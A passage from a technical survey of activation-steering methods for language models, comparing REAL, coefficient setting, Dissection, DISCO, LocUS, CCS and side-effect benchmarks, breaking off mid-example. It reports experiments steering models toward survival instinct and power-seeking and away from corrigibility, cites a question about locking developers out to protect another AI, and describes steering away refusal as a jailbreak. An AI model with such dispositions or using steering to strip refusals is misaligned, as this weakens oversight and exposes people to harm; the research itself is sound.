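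On questions about conspiracy theories, a grader judged 80% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's unsteered written answers truthful and 28% informative. With REAL, those figures rose to 84% and 48%. On myths and fairy tales, truthfulness stayed at 90%, while informativeness rose from 14% to 57%. In these two categories, then, the main change was that the model declined to comment less often. Steering sometimes made an answer worse. The unsteered model correctly said that a balloon crashed at Roswell, but the steered model mentioned debris from an unidentified flying object.

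### Other behaviors and other datasets

For some tests, REAL chooses whole layers. It combines the average score $\bar s$ of a layer's heads with the fraction $f$ of them that rank in the model's top 5%:

$$S = \bar s + f - \bar s f.$$

Zhan and colleagues steered the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked layers of Llama 2-7B-Chat towards and away from four behaviors. Steering the highest-ranked layers raised the average probability of answers that show a survival instinct from 0.53 to 0.62 in one direction and lowered it to 0.32 in the other. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, the probability started at 0.49 and changed only to 0.51 or 0.48. The lowest-ranked layers mostly had weaker or inconsistent effects, but steering them away from survival instinct still lowered its probability to 0.36. The ranking therefore only partly predicts where steering works.

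REAL can also score a layer directly by encoding its full hidden state. Zhan and colleagues did this for the conflict between context and stored knowledge in Llama-3-8B. Layers 11 to 16 had AUCs of about 0.99 or higher, but layer 20 had an AUC of 0.15. An AUC that low means the codes separate the two kinds of answer quite well, but in reverse order. Reversing the score would give an AUC of 0.85, yet REAL ranks the layer last of all 32.

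To test transfer, they applied the heads chosen on TruthfulQA to two other datasets without further tuning. CLUTRR asks about family relationships, and MQuAKE asks questions whose answers depend on an altered fact. The scores for Llama 2-7B-Chat are exact matches, in percent:

| Dataset | No steering | ITI | ITI vectors, REAL heads | LoFiT | LoFiT vectors, REAL heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 38.0 | 47.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
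| MQuAKE | 21.0 | 30.4 | 36.4 | 40.5 | 42.2 |

REAL's heads did better again, but truthfulness is probably not what transferred. In Yin and colleagues' version of MQuAKE, each prompt begins by asking the model to imagine that something false is true, so a good answer has to accept the false premise. A vector that only made the model reject falsehoods should not help. Exact-match scores also depend on the form of the answer, so the vectors may have raised scores by making answers shorter or more direct, which would be a second factor mixed in with truthfulness.

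### Whether the segments hold separate factors

Zhan and colleagues designed the segments so that some would contain information about the behavior and others would contain the rest. The loss doesn't require this. The similarity in the contrastive term is a sum over segments,

$$\hat z_i^\top \hat z_j = \sum_{u=1}^{U} \hat z_{i,u}^\top\, \hat z_{j,u},$$

so the label can be in one segment or spread over all eight. The loss also doesn't penalise a segment for containing both truthfulness and topic. The sequence models then read all eight codes, so REAL never has to identify the relevant segments.

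The evidence for separation consists of plots. For the best head in Llama 2-7B, a two-dimensional projection shows true and false answers in separate groups after quantization, and the two kinds of answer mostly use different codes. For the worst head, the answers remain mixed. The plots show that the method can distinguish heads by how well their codes classify answers, but not that truthfulness has its own segment. Training with the labels also encourages true and false answers to form separate groups.

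The ablations don't support a clean split either. These are MC1 scores with ITI's vectors, changing one setting at a time from the default of 8 segments and 32 codes:

| Setting | Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Default | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| 4 segments | 34.3 | 36.4 |
| 16 segments | 31.8 | 36.1 |
| 2 codes | 37.6 | 39.8 |
| 8 codes | 39.2 | 40.6 |
| 16 codes | 38.0 | 40.2 |
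| 128 codes | 38.6 | 41.7 |

In both models, halving or doubling the number of segments made steering worse than no steering at all. If the segments reliably separated truthfulness from everything else, the choice of heads should not depend so heavily on how many segments there are. The default setting also scored best in every comparison, so it may have been chosen using these same scores.

The results are just as sensitive to the weight of the contrastive loss. On Llama 2-7B, a weight of 0.001 gave the 39.3 in the main results, 0.01 gave 30.5, and 1 gave 28.4, about the same as no steering. The best weight was the smallest one tested, and the sweep didn't include zero, so it is unclear how much, if anything, the contrastive term contributes.

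Two experiments would address the question directly. The first is to compute the AUC from each segment alone, to see whether a few segments carry all the information about truthfulness. The second is to replace a single segment's code, decode the result into the head's output, and check whether truthfulness changes while the topic and tone stay the same. RAVEL does a similar check for a city's attributes.

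### What it costs per head

Training takes about 50 seconds and 758 MB of memory per head. Training all 1,024 heads of Llama 2-7B one after another would take about 14 hours, but the heads are independent and can be trained in parallel. ITI needs only a linear probe for each head. The training must be repeated for every new model and behavior, since Zhan and colleagues found no common pattern in where the best heads lie. Once the heads are chosen, steering takes no more computation than with ITI.

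REAL maintains its performance with less labelled data than ITI. With half the training data, its score on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 42.1 to 40.7, while ITI's fell from 36.7 to 28.3. On Qwen2.5-7B, *DEAL* reports a similarly small drop for REAL, from 41.9 to 40.3, but the paper's main results give 45.6 with the full data, which would make the drop 5.3 points.

The comparison with ITI makes it hard to tell whether the codebook is worth the extra training, because REAL differs from ITI in its non-linear encoder, discrete codes, sequence models and weighting of heads all at once. A small non-linear classifier on each head's continuous output, scored by the same AUC, would take less compute and could be tried first.

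## Steering one attribute without moving the others

REAL chooses which heads to steer, but it adds the same kind of vector as earlier methods, so it also adds any other attribute mixed into that vector. Changing the other attributes less requires changing the vector or limiting what it acts on.

### Removing the overlap between two vectors

Suppose that $u_1 = (1, 0)$ makes a model warmer and $u_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ makes it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whatever they say. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Adding $u_1$ moves the hidden state by 1 along $u_1$, but it also moves it by 0.6 along $u_2$. Subtracting the overlap gives

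$$u_1 - 0.6\,u_2 = (0.64,\ -0.48).$$

This vector is at right angles to $u_2$, so adding it doesn't move the state along $u_2$. It has length 0.8 and moves the state only 0.64 along $u_1$. Multiplying it by 1/0.64 gives $(1, -0.75)$, which has length 1.25 and moves the state a full unit along $u_1$.

For a cosine of $c$, the required length is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so at $c = 0.87$ the addition has to be about twice as long as the original vector. Longer additions push the state further from the states the model normally produces, which may disturb attributes that nobody is tracking.

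Even then, sycophancy stays the same only if later layers read it along $u_2$, so separate subspaces don't guarantee selective steering.

### Setting positions instead of adding vectors

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, steer several traits at once with mean-difference vectors at a single layer. They begin by giving each vector a usable range. On Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, the effect of the power-seeking vector flattened out below a strength of −0.6 and reversed above 0.5. For each vector, they look for the interval $[A, B]$ around zero that minimizes

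$$\tfrac12\big(|f_{\min} - f(A)| + |f_{\max} - f(B)|\big) + \gamma\Big(1 - \frac{f(B)-f(A)}{B-A}\Big),$$

where $f$ is the trait's score at a given strength and $\gamma = 0.1$. The first part favors endpoints near the lowest and highest scores, and the second favors a steep rise between them. They then relabel the endpoints as −1 and +1.

Instead of adding a fixed amount, they move every state to the same position along the vector:

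$$\tilde h = h + \langle u,\ t - h\rangle\, u.$$

Here $t$ is a target point between the mean state without the trait and the mean state with it. If $t$ is at position 1.5, a state at 0.2 moves by 1.3 and a state at 1.0 moves by 0.5.

With two overlapping vectors, the order matters. Start at zero, set the position along $u_1$ to 1, then set the position along $u_2$ to 0. The second step subtracts $0.6\,u_2$, which leaves the state at only 0.64 along $u_1$. To avoid this, Ogasawara and colleagues write the state in coordinates that belong to the steering vectors. Let the columns of $U$ be the vectors, let $Q$ be an orthonormal basis of the subspace they span, and let $V = Q^\top U$. Then

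$$z = V^{-1}Q^\top h, \qquad \tilde h = h + U(z_{\text{new}} - z).$$

Each coordinate $z_j$ is the coefficient of one steering vector. Setting one coefficient doesn't change the others or the part of the state outside the subspace, so the order in which the coefficients are set no longer matters.

However, the coefficient on a direction is different from the state's position along it. Raising $z_1$ by 1 adds $u_1$, so the state still moves 0.6 along $u_2$. In this sense, the method doesn't remove the overlap in the worked case.

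The distinction shows up in the results. Ogasawara and colleagues scored each trait by how strongly Llama preferred the multiple-choice answer that shows it. These are averages over ten ordered pairs of traits with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of the other varies, and range is how far the score moves between strengths −1 and +1:

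| Method | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Range, other trait at −1 | Range, other trait at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting positions, measured trait first | 0.98 | 3.22* | 3.04* |
| Setting positions, measured trait last | 0.36 | | |
| Setting coefficients | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

\* The range results give one figure for setting positions, without separating the two orders.

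Setting coefficients clearly beats adding both vectors, but setting the measured trait's position last gives less than half the sensitivity. This suggests that the model's answers depend more on the position along a vector than on its coefficient. Only one trait can come last, but one can solve for all the positions at once:

$$\tilde h = h + U(U^\top U)^{-1}(t - U^\top h),$$

where $t$ now lists the target positions. With two vectors, raising one position by 1 and holding the other fixed adds exactly the 1.25-long vector from the worked case. The comparison doesn't include this version, and it would be the obvious one to try next.

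Setting coefficients has a smaller advantage over adding vectors in other tests. When a language model judged written answers on a scale of 0 to 10, setting coefficients gave average ranges of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 1.9 and 2.8 for adding vectors. On Qwen3-8B, setting coefficients gave a larger range than adding vectors when the other trait was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54), but a smaller one when it was at +1 (0.38 against 0.62). On Llama 3.1 8B, with truthfulness, toxicity and bias each steered at +1, setting positions without the coordinate change did slightly better on all three than setting coefficients. On truthfulness, it scored 84.0%, compared with 78.5% for setting coefficients and 63.0% without steering.

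These experiments measure only the steered traits, so they don't show what happened to fluency, knowledge or any other trait.

### Taking a mixed vector apart

Removing an overlap requires a vector for the unwanted attribute. Often nobody knows what a mean-difference vector contains. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, propose a way to find out, called Steering Vector Dissection:

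1. Collect the hidden states of every response token in a positive and a negative set of texts.
2. For each positive state, find the negative state in the same batch with the highest cosine similarity, and subtract it. Similar states often come from the same or a related token, so the difference should mostly reflect the context.
3. Train a small SAE on these differences, with 16 features of which about four are active at a time. The decoder has no offset, so each reconstructed difference is a sum of decoder vectors with non-negative weights.
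4. Steer with each of the 16 decoder vectors, have a language model describe what changed in the text, and keep the vectors that have a distinct, relevant and reliable effect.

They tested this at two depths of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with two pairs of datasets. One pair contrasts biomedical questions with general instructions. At the later layer of Qwen, the SAE split the biomedical vector into components for cell signaling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The mean difference itself had scattered effects, and on different prompts it introduced mouse models, neuroinflammation or even the fuel consumption of heavy traffic.

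Hiramatsu and colleagues measured this scatter by having a language model name the main concept that steering had introduced into each of 128 answers, then computing the average similarity between those names. In this example, the average was 0.21 for the mean difference and 0.33 for the SAE vectors. The SAE vectors had the higher average in seven of the eight settings.

Some of that gain comes from the filtering in step 4. When 16 randomly chosen differences replaced the SAE vectors and were filtered in the same way, some passed in seven settings, and in five of those they also beat the mean difference. But only 13 random vectors passed in total, compared with 36 from the SAE.

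Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a simpler method that finds the main directions of a set of vectors without training. It did about as well as the SAE on consistency, scoring higher in five of eight settings. But its vectors were less relevant to the data, and for the biomedical set they included climate change and environmental damage. The SAE also gave finer concepts as its number of features grew. On the other dataset, raising that number from 16 to 128 increased the surviving vectors from 7 to 33, while SVD went from 7 to 11.

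Once a component has a vector, one can subtract it from the mean difference, as in the worked case. Removing a component that worked against the rest of the vector strengthened steering at the earlier layer of both models but had little effect at the later layer.

A vector can score high on consistency while changing more than one attribute, for example by always bringing disease into the text and always making it more formal. The steering was also very strong, with the added vector 0.6 to 1.2 times as long as an average hidden state. Some outputs were repetitive gibberish, and the experiments include no test of fluency or other abilities.

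### When paired differences identify the factors

Dissection builds on the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues introduced in 2025. An SSAE also learns from differences between pairs of hidden states, but its features provably match the true factors under certain conditions. The states in a pair may differ in several factors at once, and nobody has to label which ones.

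Let $\delta c$ list the changes in the factors between two texts, and let $\delta h$ be the change in the hidden state. The SSAE assumes that

$$\delta h = A\,\delta c$$

for some fixed matrix $A$. It learns to reconstruct $\delta h$ from as few active features as possible. Each feature then equals one factor, up to order and scale, if:

- the relation is linear, and no two different changes in the factors produce the same $\delta h$
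- for any two factors, some pairs of texts change the first without the second, and others change the second without the first
- the sizes of the changes vary continuously, so they almost never cancel exactly
- the SSAE has as many features as there are varying factors, and training finds the best solution

An example with two factors shows why sparsity helps. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in language, a third only in tense, and a third in both. If each feature matches one factor, an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 features are active per pair. If the features instead represent the sum and difference of the two factors, both are active in nearly every pair, so the average is about 2. Training therefore favors the first set, which is sparser.

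If tense changes only in pairs where language changes too, the features "language plus tense" and "tense" are exactly as sparse as the correct ones, so training could learn either set. If it learns the wrong set, steering the "tense" feature raises tense by 1 and lowers language by 1.

The condition on continuous changes matters for yes-or-no factors. Suppose language and tense each switch between two fixed values, a share $p$ of the pairs changes both, and the rest change only one. An average of $1 + p$ correct features are then active. For features that encode the sum and difference of the two changes, the average is $2 - p$, because one of them cancels when both factors change. When $p$ is above one half, these mixed features are sparser and the SSAE would learn them instead, so pairs that change few factors are safer.

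The proof also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the model responds to each factor separately. When Mueller and colleagues steered SSAE features, for example, the side effects were large. Dissection has an even weaker guarantee, because it fixes the number of features at 16 regardless of the data. With a different random seed, it found similar but not identical vectors.

### Separate strengths for queries and values

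*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) also steers with the mean difference, but adds it to the query and value vectors inside attention heads. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to get attention weights, then outputs the weighted average of those tokens' values.

If $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the keys of two tokens and $d'$ is the head's width, adding $\alpha_q q$ to every query multiplies the ratio of their attention weights by

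$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_q\, q^\top(k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d'}}\right).$$

If the expression in brackets is 0.7, token $i$ gets twice as much weight relative to token $j$ as before. Adding $\alpha_v v$ to every value adds the same vector to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1. Adding a vector to every key has no effect, since it changes all of a token's attention scores by the same amount.

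Torop and colleagues also prove that steering the input to an attention layer is the same as steering its queries and values with equal strength. DISCO lets the two strengths be set separately. This was useful because queries tolerated three to eight times as much steering as values before the text degraded. "Disentangled" in the method's full name refers to these two strengths, not to separate attributes.

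The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B and compared DISCO with steering at seven other places in the model, including layer outputs and the head outputs that ITI uses. A version of DISCO did best in 13 of 16 tests. In the test of increasing Llama's power-seeking, DISCO raised a language-model judge's rating from 1.83 to 3.11 on a scale of 1 to 4. Steering the attention input reached 2.91, head outputs 2.62 and layer outputs 2.49. On TruthfulQA's open questions, value steering raised the share of Llama's answers that were both true and informative from 46.1% to 83.1%. Most of this gain came from informativeness, which rose from 65.0% to 96.7%, while truthfulness rose only from 80.7% to 85.2%.

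To limit side effects, the behavior tests allowed at most 3% incoherent or ungrammatical answers on validation data. They didn't measure whether steering a model towards power-seeking also increased its expressed interest in wealth, though the study included both traits. A mean difference that mixes two attributes will also mix them in the queries and values. Steering queries alone is attractive for selectivity because it adds no new vector to the head's output and only changes which tokens the head draws on.

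### A subspace taken from the output vocabulary

*Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) limits steering to certain heads and certain directions within them. It starts from the vectors the model uses to score output words, such as those for "terrible" and "wonderful" when steering sentiment.

1. Compare word frequencies in texts with and without the attribute, and keep about 140 words that best distinguish the two sets.
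2. For each head, find the 50 word vectors that together best reconstruct its outputs $Y$. The same 50 have to serve for all the examples. The head's score is the share of $Y$ that they explain, $1 - \|Y - \hat Y\|^2/\|Y\|^2$.
3. Keep the heads that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. In the 7–8B models this left 32 to 49 heads out of about 1,000.
4. In each of these heads, project the mean difference onto the subspace of 20 word vectors, translated back into the head's own coordinates. That is about 16% of a head's dimensions.
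5. Scale up the result so that the total size of the intervention matches unrestricted steering, then choose the strength on validation data.

REAL and ITI look for heads that detect an attribute, whereas LocUS looks for heads that write it. Tallini and colleagues found that probes could detect the attributes in many heads, but that only a few heads wrote strongly in the relevant word directions.

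They tried to reduce toxicity, positive sentiment and sycophancy in three models. The baselines were the mean difference at every layer, ITI, and a method that selects heads within one layer. These are some of the results, with toxicity and positive sentiment in percent and sycophancy on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model and target | Unsteered | Mean difference | ITI | LocUS | Perplexity: unsteered | Mean difference | LocUS |
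|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, toxicity | 23.7 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Mistral-7B, positive sentiment | 63.0 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B, sycophancy | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| Llama-8B, toxicity | 13.2 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 2.0 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-8B, sycophancy | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.4 |

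LocUS beat the mean difference in eight of the nine combinations of model and target. In the ninth, sycophancy in Llama, no method helped.

The evidence that LocUS spares everything else is weaker. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the steered model predicts ordinary text (here, the openings of Wikipedia articles), rose far more with LocUS in most tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the unsteered model's. But the mean difference did equally well, and Tallini and colleagues had ruled out any steering strength that noticeably lowered MMLU accuracy or more than doubled perplexity on validation data. Comparing the methods at strengths that shift the target equally far would be more informative.

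The choice of heads also accounts for most of the gain. For toxicity and sentiment, steering the selected heads without the word subspace beat mean-difference steering in all three models. Adding the subspace improved the target attribute in only five of the nine combinations of model and attribute, though the effect was sometimes large, as when it lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 31.5 to 14.9. A 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, with larger shifts in the target attribute and higher perplexity.

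The method needs an attribute that shows in word choice. Negative reviews contain words like "stupid", but an attribute such as following an argument to its conclusion has no obvious vocabulary. A person can read and edit the word list, which could be valuable. Someone reducing toxicity could remove words for demographic groups, so that steering doesn't suppress discussion of those groups. Tallini and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

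### Filtering out what other classes share

Given labelled examples of many concepts, we can use the other concepts to identify variation that is irrelevant to the one being steered. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in contrastive covariance steering (CCS).

They measure the target concept's displacement $\delta_t$ from the average of all the class means, instead of from a single negative set. For each class $c$, the scatter matrix $S_c$ is the average of $(h-\mu_G)(h-\mu_G)^\top$ over its examples, where $\mu_G$ is that overall average. They then compute

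$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{|\mathcal N_t|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal N_t} S_c, \qquad v_t = W_tW_t^\top \delta_t.$$

The set $\mathcal N_t$ contains the other classes, $r$ sets how heavily to penalize their variation, and the columns of $W_t$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$. The projection keeps directions in which the target class varies a lot and the others vary little.

For example, let the first coordinate be anger and the second be topic. The angry texts happen to be mostly about sport, so $\delta_t = (1, 0.8)$. Suppose the scatter matrices are

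$$S_t = \begin{pmatrix}1.2 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1.0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar S_{\text{others}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2 & 0\\ 0 & 2.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $r = 1$ and $k = 1$, the steering vector contains 0.35 units of topic per unit of anger, down from 0.8. With $r = 3$, it contains 0.14. The filter works here because the other classes vary a lot in topic. If their topic scatter were only 0.2, the vector would contain 0.88 units with $r = 1$, slightly more than with no filter. CCS can remove a confound only if the confound also varies in the other classes.

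Xenos and colleagues tested this by introducing a confound. For ten concepts from AxBench, they drew about 90% of the examples from a single topic. The unfiltered displacement then had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The CCS vector had a cosine of 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, a loss of 12% compared with balanced data. Removing the topic direction using topic labels gave 0.583, so CCS scored nearly as well without those labels.

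The main experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, with six other steering methods as baselines. CCS did best among the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. These are the Gemma results, on a scale of 0 to 2 for AxBench and 0 to 100 for the others:

| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
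| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Best of the other five baselines | 85.7 | 0.53 | 76.7 | 78.4 |
| CCS, fixed $k = 32$ and $r = 1$ | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned for each concept | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

A plain instruction still did best on AxBench. On personality, CCS beat the mean difference only after tuning for each concept, so a user with little validation data should expect weaker results. Like AxBench, the personality and emotion tests account for fluency and instruction-following. They count only steering strengths at which both stayed above 85%, so the steered text was readable and on task. But an anger vector that also made every answer more masculine could still pass these thresholds. The planted-confound test is better evidence of selectivity, though it measures the topic in the vector,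 not in the text.

### What each method needs and holds fixed

| Method | Data | What stays fixed by design | Side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting coefficients | positive and negative examples of each attribute | coefficients of the other steering vectors | the other steered trait |
| Dissection | one positive and one negative set, 8,192 texts each | nothing | none directly |
| SSAE | unlabelled pairs that change varying sets of factors | the other factors, if the conditions hold | other labelled factors, in Mueller and colleagues' tests |
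| DISCO | one positive and one negative set | queries and values in all but the chosen heads | incoherent text |
| LocUS | one positive and one negative set, 512 texts each | outputs of other heads, and directions outside the word subspace | knowledge and perplexity |
| CCS | labelled examples of several concepts | directions it filters out | fluency and following the prompt |

An edit that holds other attributes fixed does so only at the point of intervention. Later layers compute from the edited state, so they can still change those attributes.

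If the attributes to protect can be named and labelled, the first approach to try is using those labels to hold the attributes' positions fixed, since only this approach targets a particular side effect among those covered here. CCS is a good choice when there are many labelled concepts but no list of confounds. Dissection is more useful for inspecting a vector whose contents are unknown. DISCO and LocUS are mostly for finding where steering has the largest effect, and either could be combined with a cleaner vector. None of the experiments on these five newer methods checks a broad set of unrelated behaviors, which requires a dedicated side-effect benchmark.

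### Attributes that overlap in meaning

Sometimes two vectors overlap because the attributes do. The vectors for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AIs had a cosine of 0.87 in Llama 2. One of the coordination questions asks whether the model would lock developers out of their system to protect another AI, and answering yes shows both coordination and power-seeking. Removing the power-seeking direction from the coordination vector discards 76% of its squared length. The remainder may represent harmless cooperation or nothing recognizable, but it no longer represents the attribute that the examples defined.

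Warmth and sycophancy are a less clear case. People can be kind while disagreeing, so the two are separable in principle. Ogasawara and colleagues built their warmth data to reflect this, with 1,000 prompts and five answers to each that ranged from very cold to very warm but gave the same advice. They then tried to make Llama less sycophantic and warmer at the same time. The figures are the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer:

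| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, adding vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, setting coefficients | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Even the best combination left the model much less warm than it was before steering. An additive version of the coordinate method scored 42.0 for warmth. By the formula above, adding to a coordinate is the same as ordinary steering, so the gain over 30.0 presumably comes from a difference in step size rather than from orthogonalization.

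In the table, adding warmth hardly changed sycophancy, but removing sycophancy cut warmth by more than half. The training data may explain this asymmetry. The warmth examples held agreement fixed, whereas the sycophancy examples came from an existing dataset that didn't control for warmth. Very few of the training examples were warm but not flattering. Better data might therefore help more than further geometric adjustments. One could collect warm and cold versions of both agreeing and disagreeing answers, then compute the sycophancy vector separately within the warm and the cold answers and average the two.

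If nobody can write convincing examples of one attribute without the other, there is no separate attribute to steer. It makes sense to ask for less flattery with the same warmth, because a person can recognize a good answer. Asking for more power-seeking with no wish for influence doesn't make sense, even if the two vectors can be made perpendicular.

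## Checking what else a steered model changes

Selectivity scores measure the effects of steering on only a few labelled factors. A deployed model that has been steered to be warmer, for example, must still refuse harmful requests, reason well and deal honestly with users. One can check this by giving the steered and unsteered models the same prompts on topics unrelated to the steering and comparing their answers.

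### A score for unintended changes

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark from 18 datasets to check for the side effects of steering. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias. Reducing refusal makes a model comply with harmful requests, so the refusal results describe the side effects of a jailbreak.

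Their entanglement score is the root-mean-square change over the datasets outside the target:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{other}}|}\sum_{d \in P_{\text{other}}}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}.$$

Here $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$. Suppose someone steers a model to hallucinate less and then tests it on three other datasets, where higher is better:

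| Dataset | Unsteered | Steered | Change | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 80 | 74 | −6 | 36 |
| Answers free of sycophancy | 60 | 68 | +8 | 64 |
| Science questions | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The entanglement is $\sqrt{100/3}$, or 5.8 points. A plain average of the changes would be only +0.7, because the gain and the loss nearly cancel. Squaring the changes prevents this but also removes their signs, so the score would still be 5.8 if the model had gained 6 points on moral dilemmas and lost 8 on sycophancy.

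The score also depends on which datasets are in the list. Adding three more that steering doesn't affect would lower it to 4.1 without any change in the model's behavior. Chance fluctuations raise the score on average, though in a single test they can hide part of a real change. Some of the benchmark's datasets have only about 110 prompts, so one changed verdict moves that dataset's result by 0.9 points.

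### Separating harm from benefit

To recover the sign, Siu and colleagues split the squared score into two parts:

$$\text{Entanglement}^2 = \text{Harm}^2 + \text{Benefit}^2.$$

The first part includes only changes for the worse, which come to 36/3 = 12 in the example. The second includes only improvements, which come to 64/3 = 21.3, so harm makes up 36% of the total.

Over three models, five methods and three steered perspectives, they counted 990 changes, of which 515 were harmful, 343 beneficial and 132 zero. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the (squared) entanglement but only 52% of the count, so they were typically larger. If every change has equal weight, the root-mean-square harmful change was about 1.9 times the beneficial one. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

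| Steered | Measured | Entanglement | Harm | Benefit | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Social behaviors | 12.9 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 99% |
| Refusal | Moral judgment | 9.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 92% |
| Refusal | Honesty and factuality | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 30% |
| Hallucination | Moral judgment | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 90% |
| Hallucination | Reasoning | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 91% |
| Bias | Social behaviors | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 67% |

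Social behaviors include sycophancy and attempts to keep users talking. Reasoning hardly changed whatever the target, so a test of general ability alone would have missed most of the harm. The sign matters because an entanglement score that looks bad can consist mostly of improvement, as the 6.6 in the third row does.

The breakdown leaves out political views because neither a leftward nor a rightward shift counts as harmful. But steering against hallucination shifted models' views by up to 25% to the right and up to 28% to the left. A report should include such shifts separately from the harm score.

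The standard setup excluded any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions (a KL divergence above 0.1). Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. For refusal, steering only on prompts that resemble the target was as effective as steering without the filter, and entanglement stayed close to the filtered level. This method did worse for bias, where the target prompts are too similar to ordinary ones to tell apart.

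### A matrix of 67 behaviors

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behavior affects many others, using a list of 67 behaviors such as empathy, giving examples and strictness in refusing. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with mean-difference vectors, using only the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behavior they targeted.

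Very strong steering ruins the text, so its scores mean little. Each vector was therefore tested to find the widest range of strengths at which every sampled text passed two checks. The text's perplexity under the unsteered model could rise by at most 20%, and its ratio of unique content had to be at least 0.3, which catches repetition.

They then generated four texts per prompt at each of five strengths in that range, on 96 prompts that gave different behaviors a chance to appear. A language model scored every text on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4. For each prompt $p$, they fitted a line to the scores for behavior $j$ against the strength of steering behavior $i$. The average slope is one entry of the *cross-effect matrix*:

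$$M_{ij} = \frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\hat\beta_{ijp}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}.$$

Multiplying the slope by the width of the range, $w_i$, gives the total change in score. For example, if the score for initiative rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.8 as the strength goes from −0.02 to 0.02, the slope is 20 and the total change is 0.8.

With thousands of entries per matrix, some will look large by chance. Ong and colleagues used a t-test to compare each average slope with its variation across prompts, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. In a small control, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. When they built the matrix twice from separate halves of the prompts, the two versions had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86.

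Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs had a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The design could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.1 points, so weaker side effects may be missing.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix: the model either elaborated more (with more examples, initiative and explanation) or became terser. The pattern remained after correcting for length, so the judge's reaction to length doesn't explain it. Removing the pattern left roughly half of the significant effects largely unchanged, so checking only for longer answers would not be enough.

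### Predicting side effects before steering

Similarity in direction between two steering vectors is a weak predictor of side effects, although it is a common shortcut for finding them. In the cross-effect matrix, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variance. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal, so a low cosine is not evidence that a vector is safe.

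Cosine similarity also can't represent effects that differ by direction. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. A two-dimensional example shows how it can happen. Let the steering vectors be $v_T = (1, 0)$ for thoroughness and $v_U = (0, 1)$ for uncertainty, and let later layers read the two behaviors with $r_T = (1, -1)$ and $r_U = (1, 1)$. Then

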